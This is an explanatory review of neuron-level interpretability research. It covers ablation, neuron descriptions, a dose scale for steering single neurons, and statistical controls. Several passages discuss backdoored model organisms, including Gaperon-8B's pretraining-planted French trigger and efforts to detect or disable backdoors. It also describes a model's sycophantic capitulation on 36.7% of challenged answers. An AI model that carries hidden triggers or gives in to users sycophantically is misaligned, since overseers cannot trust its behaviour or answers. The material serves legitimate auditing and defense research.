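Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Counting the two sides separately makes sense because a gated neuron can either add its write direction or subtract it.

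In Cammarata's account, much apparent polysemanticity arises as a neuron's function broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these inputs were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

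The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations in each run raised the model's average prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%.

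They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and putting these simulated values into the original model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The last result is the most relevant to a behaviour switch, because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron.

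Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper and the author is John. An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative on these questions, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its write direction, and a researcher who assumed positive activations would get its effect backwards.

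In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable, and the same could be true of a conditional behaviour.

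### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so every neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared these counterparts in several kinds of model organism, including models with backdoors, to find the neurons behind the planted behaviours. They also built auditing methods that use the weights to search for such behaviours, and found that neurons help an auditor discover them.

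They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining. A planted trigger might therefore work by activating a neuron that already promotes French words, rather than by creating a new "trigger neuron".

Liu and colleagues, who developed perturbation probing, found something similar when they compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training. All the changes above their detection threshold were in attention, and none involved the 50 neurons their method had identified. They suggest that training taught attention to send signals through existing neurons. Many smaller changes to feed-forward weights could also have contributed without being detected.

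A neuron-by-neuron comparison can miss a neuron that matters if its weights stayed the same and only its input changed. The method is also hard to apply to Gaperon-8B because its developers planted the trigger during pretraining, so there is no otherwise identical model without the trigger to compare it with.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether existing neurons could be used to detect harmful text and steer models. They chose neurons from their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words their outputs made more likely. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding their write directions to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. This is good evidence that write directions are useful for steering, but not that the model uses the same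 neurons when it produces the behaviour without steering.

### Objections to the neuron revival

The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), from an online research group, reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

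The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of about 8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. These figures weaken the claim that models are sparse, but they concern everything a model does to predict a token, and a single behaviour might need far fewer neurons.

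Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviours. Gaperon-8B could lose its French response entirely with almost no change in its average loss, because the trigger rarely occurs in ordinary text. If 500 neurons each added 0.01 to the logit difference after the trigger, they would add 5 in total, nearly enough to account for the switch, but each activation might be weak enough for Tigges and colleagues' method to remove.

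The choice of text affects descriptions too. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on the prompts in the test, whereas interpretability is meant largely to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate almost all the time and still omit a neuron's response to three particular Latin words. The 95% accuracy also comes from a fairly easy comparison with random text, and near-miss triggers would be a harder test.

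Recent work gives researchers good reason to examine individual neurons before training a sparse autoencoder. But an interpretable neuron may not control anything, and a behaviour can depend on hundreds of interpretable neurons. Researchers can find out how many matter only by intervening on them.

### How hard to push one neuron

An intervention on a single neuron can fail because the change is too small to affect the behaviour or so large that the model produces nonsense. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, June 2026) proposes a common scale for such changes. Liu is also first author on the perturbation-probing paper.

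Let $r$ be the residual stream at some layer and $v$ a neuron's write direction. The researcher adds $t$ copies of $v$, which gives $r+tv$. In most models this has the same effect as raising the neuron's activation by $t$. The dose $g$ compares the length of the addition with the length of the stream:

$$g=\frac{t\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}=\frac{t}{B},\qquad B=\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

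Liu calls $B$ the coherence budget. At $t=B$, the addition is as long as the stream itself.

Later layers rescale the stream before they read it, so what matters is how far the addition turns it towards $v$. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and $v$ measures this. Liu found that write directions are usually almost perpendicular to the stream at first, so $r\cdot v\approx 0$ and

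$$\cos\theta=\frac{(r+tv)\cdot v}{\lVert r+tv\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{t\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2+t^2\lVert v\rVert^2}}=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

The last step divides the top and bottom by $\lVert r\rVert$.

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the write direction has length 2, so the budget is 50. Adding 25 copies gives a dose of 0.5 and a cosine of $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.45. In an earlier layer where the stream has length 10, the same 25 copies give a dose of 5 and a cosine of 0.98, so the stream now points almost entirely along the write direction. An experiment that uses the same $t$ in every layer therefore applies very different doses across layers.

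Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This mainly confirms that the write directions start out nearly perpendicular to the stream, since the rest follows from geometry.

Liu then defines two points on the cosine scale: the flip point, where the behaviour changes, and the collapse point, where the text breaks down into repetition or gibberish. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently only if the flip point comes first, and Liu calls the range between them the control window.

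Liu acknowledges that this rule is close to a definition. It becomes a testable theory only if researchers can predict the flip point and the collapse point in advance. They can partly predict the collapse point. In five Qwen and Llama models, text collapsed at average doses between 1.37 and 1.65, which correspond to a cosine of about 0.8 to 0.85, but in Gemma 3 it collapsed at a dose of 0.31. Liu found no formula for the flip point, so researchers have to measure it or estimate it from similar behaviours.

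Liu tested the theory by forecasting whether 15 new neurons would have a control window. These neurons were all linked to refusals, not to language or arithmetic. The forecast was right for 11 neurons. Ten of the 15 had a window, so always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten. The predicted collapse points are somewhat better evidence, with an average error of 0.14. By Liu's criteria, a neuron that never affects the behaviour does not count against the theory, which makes the theory harder to refute.

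### A language neuron and an arithmetic neuron

Two of the neurons that Liu studied change harmless behaviours that are easy to score:

| | Language neuron | Arithmetic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layer | 25 | 19 |
| Change in behaviour | English to Chinese | Addition to multiplication |
| Flip point (cosine) | 0.32 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Collapse point (cosine) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
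| When the change appears | First token | Eighth token |

Both neurons work when the researcher subtracts the write direction instead of adding it, so the table gives the cosines without their signs.

Driving the language neuron made Qwen3-4B answer all 12 English prompts in Chinese. For example, it explained in Chinese what a computer is. The model answered in Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. When Liu gave matched doses to ten random neurons in the same layer, the model kept writing fluent English, so the effect does not seem to come from disturbing the layer in general.

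Driving the arithmetic neuron made Llama-3.1-8B complete "3 + 4 =" with "3 × 4 = 12". The product never appeared before the eighth token, however strongly the neuron was driven. Liu also compared the log-probabilities of the two complete answers without letting the model generate text. Driving the neuron raised the product's log-probability minus the sum's from −3.5 to about −0.4, so the sum still seemed more likely. A researcher who relied on that score, or on the next token alone, would have missed the switch.

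Liu found no such neuron for two other behaviours. None of the 1,200 neurons tested in Llama-3.1-8B made the model answer in the data format JSON, although the model did so on all six prompts that asked for it. A faster search of 57,344 neurons found some that produced an opening brace, but none that reliably led to valid JSON. Liu also searched for a neuron that would reverse the order of a sorted list and found none. A single neuron can therefore control some behaviours, but there is no reason to expect this for every trigger.

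### Forcing a behaviour and normal use

Driving one neuron in Qwen3-4B switches the language every time. Liu and colleagues had earlier ablated up to 200 language neurons in the same model without producing any Chinese on English prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating 200 neurons did not change the language in either direction.

These results are compatible. Ablation removes only what a neuron already contributes, while driving the neuron can push the model far beyond anything the neuron does on ordinary text. Suppose the language neuron has a budget of 50 and an activation of −1 on an English prompt. Ablating it changes the dose by 0.02. Reaching the flip point of 0.32 takes a dose of about 0.34, or an activation of about −17.

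The two experiments probably also involved different neurons. The 50 highest-ranked language neurons were all in layers 32 to 35, whereas the one Liu drove is in layer 25. Perturbation probing favours neurons that write directly towards the output words. Liu argues that neurons that can switch a behaviour often write in other directions, which later layers amplify. A gradient-based ranking placed Liu's language neuron in the bottom few percent.

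Forcing a behaviour through a neuron therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that neuron. To test whether Qwen3-4B normally switches to Chinese through this one, a researcher would record its activation on prompts that the model answers in Chinese. If the activation stays near −1, the neuron can't be what normally selects Chinese. If it reaches −17, the neuron is a serious candidate, and the researcher would then return it to its English value to see whether the model stops writing Chinese. These are the two mixed cells of the two-by-two test, with values that the model produces itself.

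The language neuron also helps explain why adding a Chinese direction to this model's residual stream stopped working from layer 24 onwards. The output language cannot be final by then, because the neuron in layer 25 can still change it. The added vector had a fixed size and may have been too small to work in the late layers, although the two experiments also added different directions.

### Testing a group of neurons

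If no single neuron controls a behaviour, a group may. Researchers usually rank the neurons, intervene on the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plot the effect against the size of the group. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model, using 16 prompts that contained false claims:

| Neurons ablated | False claims corrected (of 16) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 |
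| 3–4 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6–10 | 4 |

This curve falls mainly in two steps, at the second and fifth neurons, whereas a smooth decline would suggest that many neurons each contribute a little. The size of a step depends on the neurons already ablated, so it doesn't measure the effect of the last neuron alone. Ablating only the first neuron changed one answer and ablating only the second changed two, but ablating both changed five. With a different ranking, another neuron might have appeared to cause the drop.

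The exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers repeated the test five times, each time with a random set of eight of the same prompts, and the model made no corrections once they had ablated five neurons. If it could still correct four of the 16 false claims, some of those corrections should have appeared in the repeats.

The selected neurons need to have a larger effect than random groups of the same size from the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, ablating 50 neurons linked to the wording of refusals lowered the logit difference by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. But random neurons are a weak control if most neurons are barely active on any given token. If only 8% of activations matter, as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment, a random group of 50 contains about four that matter. A stricter control would also match the neurons'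 activations and the lengths of their write directions.

The number of random groups or neurons tested also matters. Liu's ten random neurons all failed to switch the language, but with so few tested, up to 28% of the neurons in that layer could still switch it (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If 300 random neurons had all failed, the upper limit would be about 1%.

Held-out prompts are especially important here, because a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would pick out about 3,500 of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of brain regions it tested, found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.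 Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Even a real effect often shrinks on new prompts. When Liu and colleagues doubled the activations of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B, the share of false claims the model corrected rose by 32 percentage points on the 16 prompts they had used to find the neurons. It rose by 28 points on 50 new prompts and by 14 points on 200 questions from a public test. A researcher can also rank the neurons separately on two halves of the prompts and compare the lists. For the refusal neurons, the two lists of 50 shared 47 neurons.

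The side effects of ablating a group of neurons can change how researchers interpret the group. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-2B 30 factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model gave in on 36.7% of them, but never after the researchers ablated 20 neurons. Ablating ten neurons from the same group also stopped the model from correcting false claims in a user's first message. Its correction rate on the 200 public questions fell from 51.5% to 0%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever claim it has just read, whether the user's or its own. Without the second result, they might have concluded that the neurons cause sycophancy.

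In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding directions to their activations. They found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage this causes to a model's written answers. A direction based on a probe for backdoors worked no better than random ones, which shows the value of random controls.

For the French trigger, a researcher should ablate a group of neurons and then have the model write whole passages, including ordinary French, ordinary English and responses to the German trigger. If the model can no longer continue a French text in French, the group is probably part of its general ability to write French. If both triggers stop working but ordinary French and English are unaffected, the neurons may detect or carry a signal that the two triggers share.
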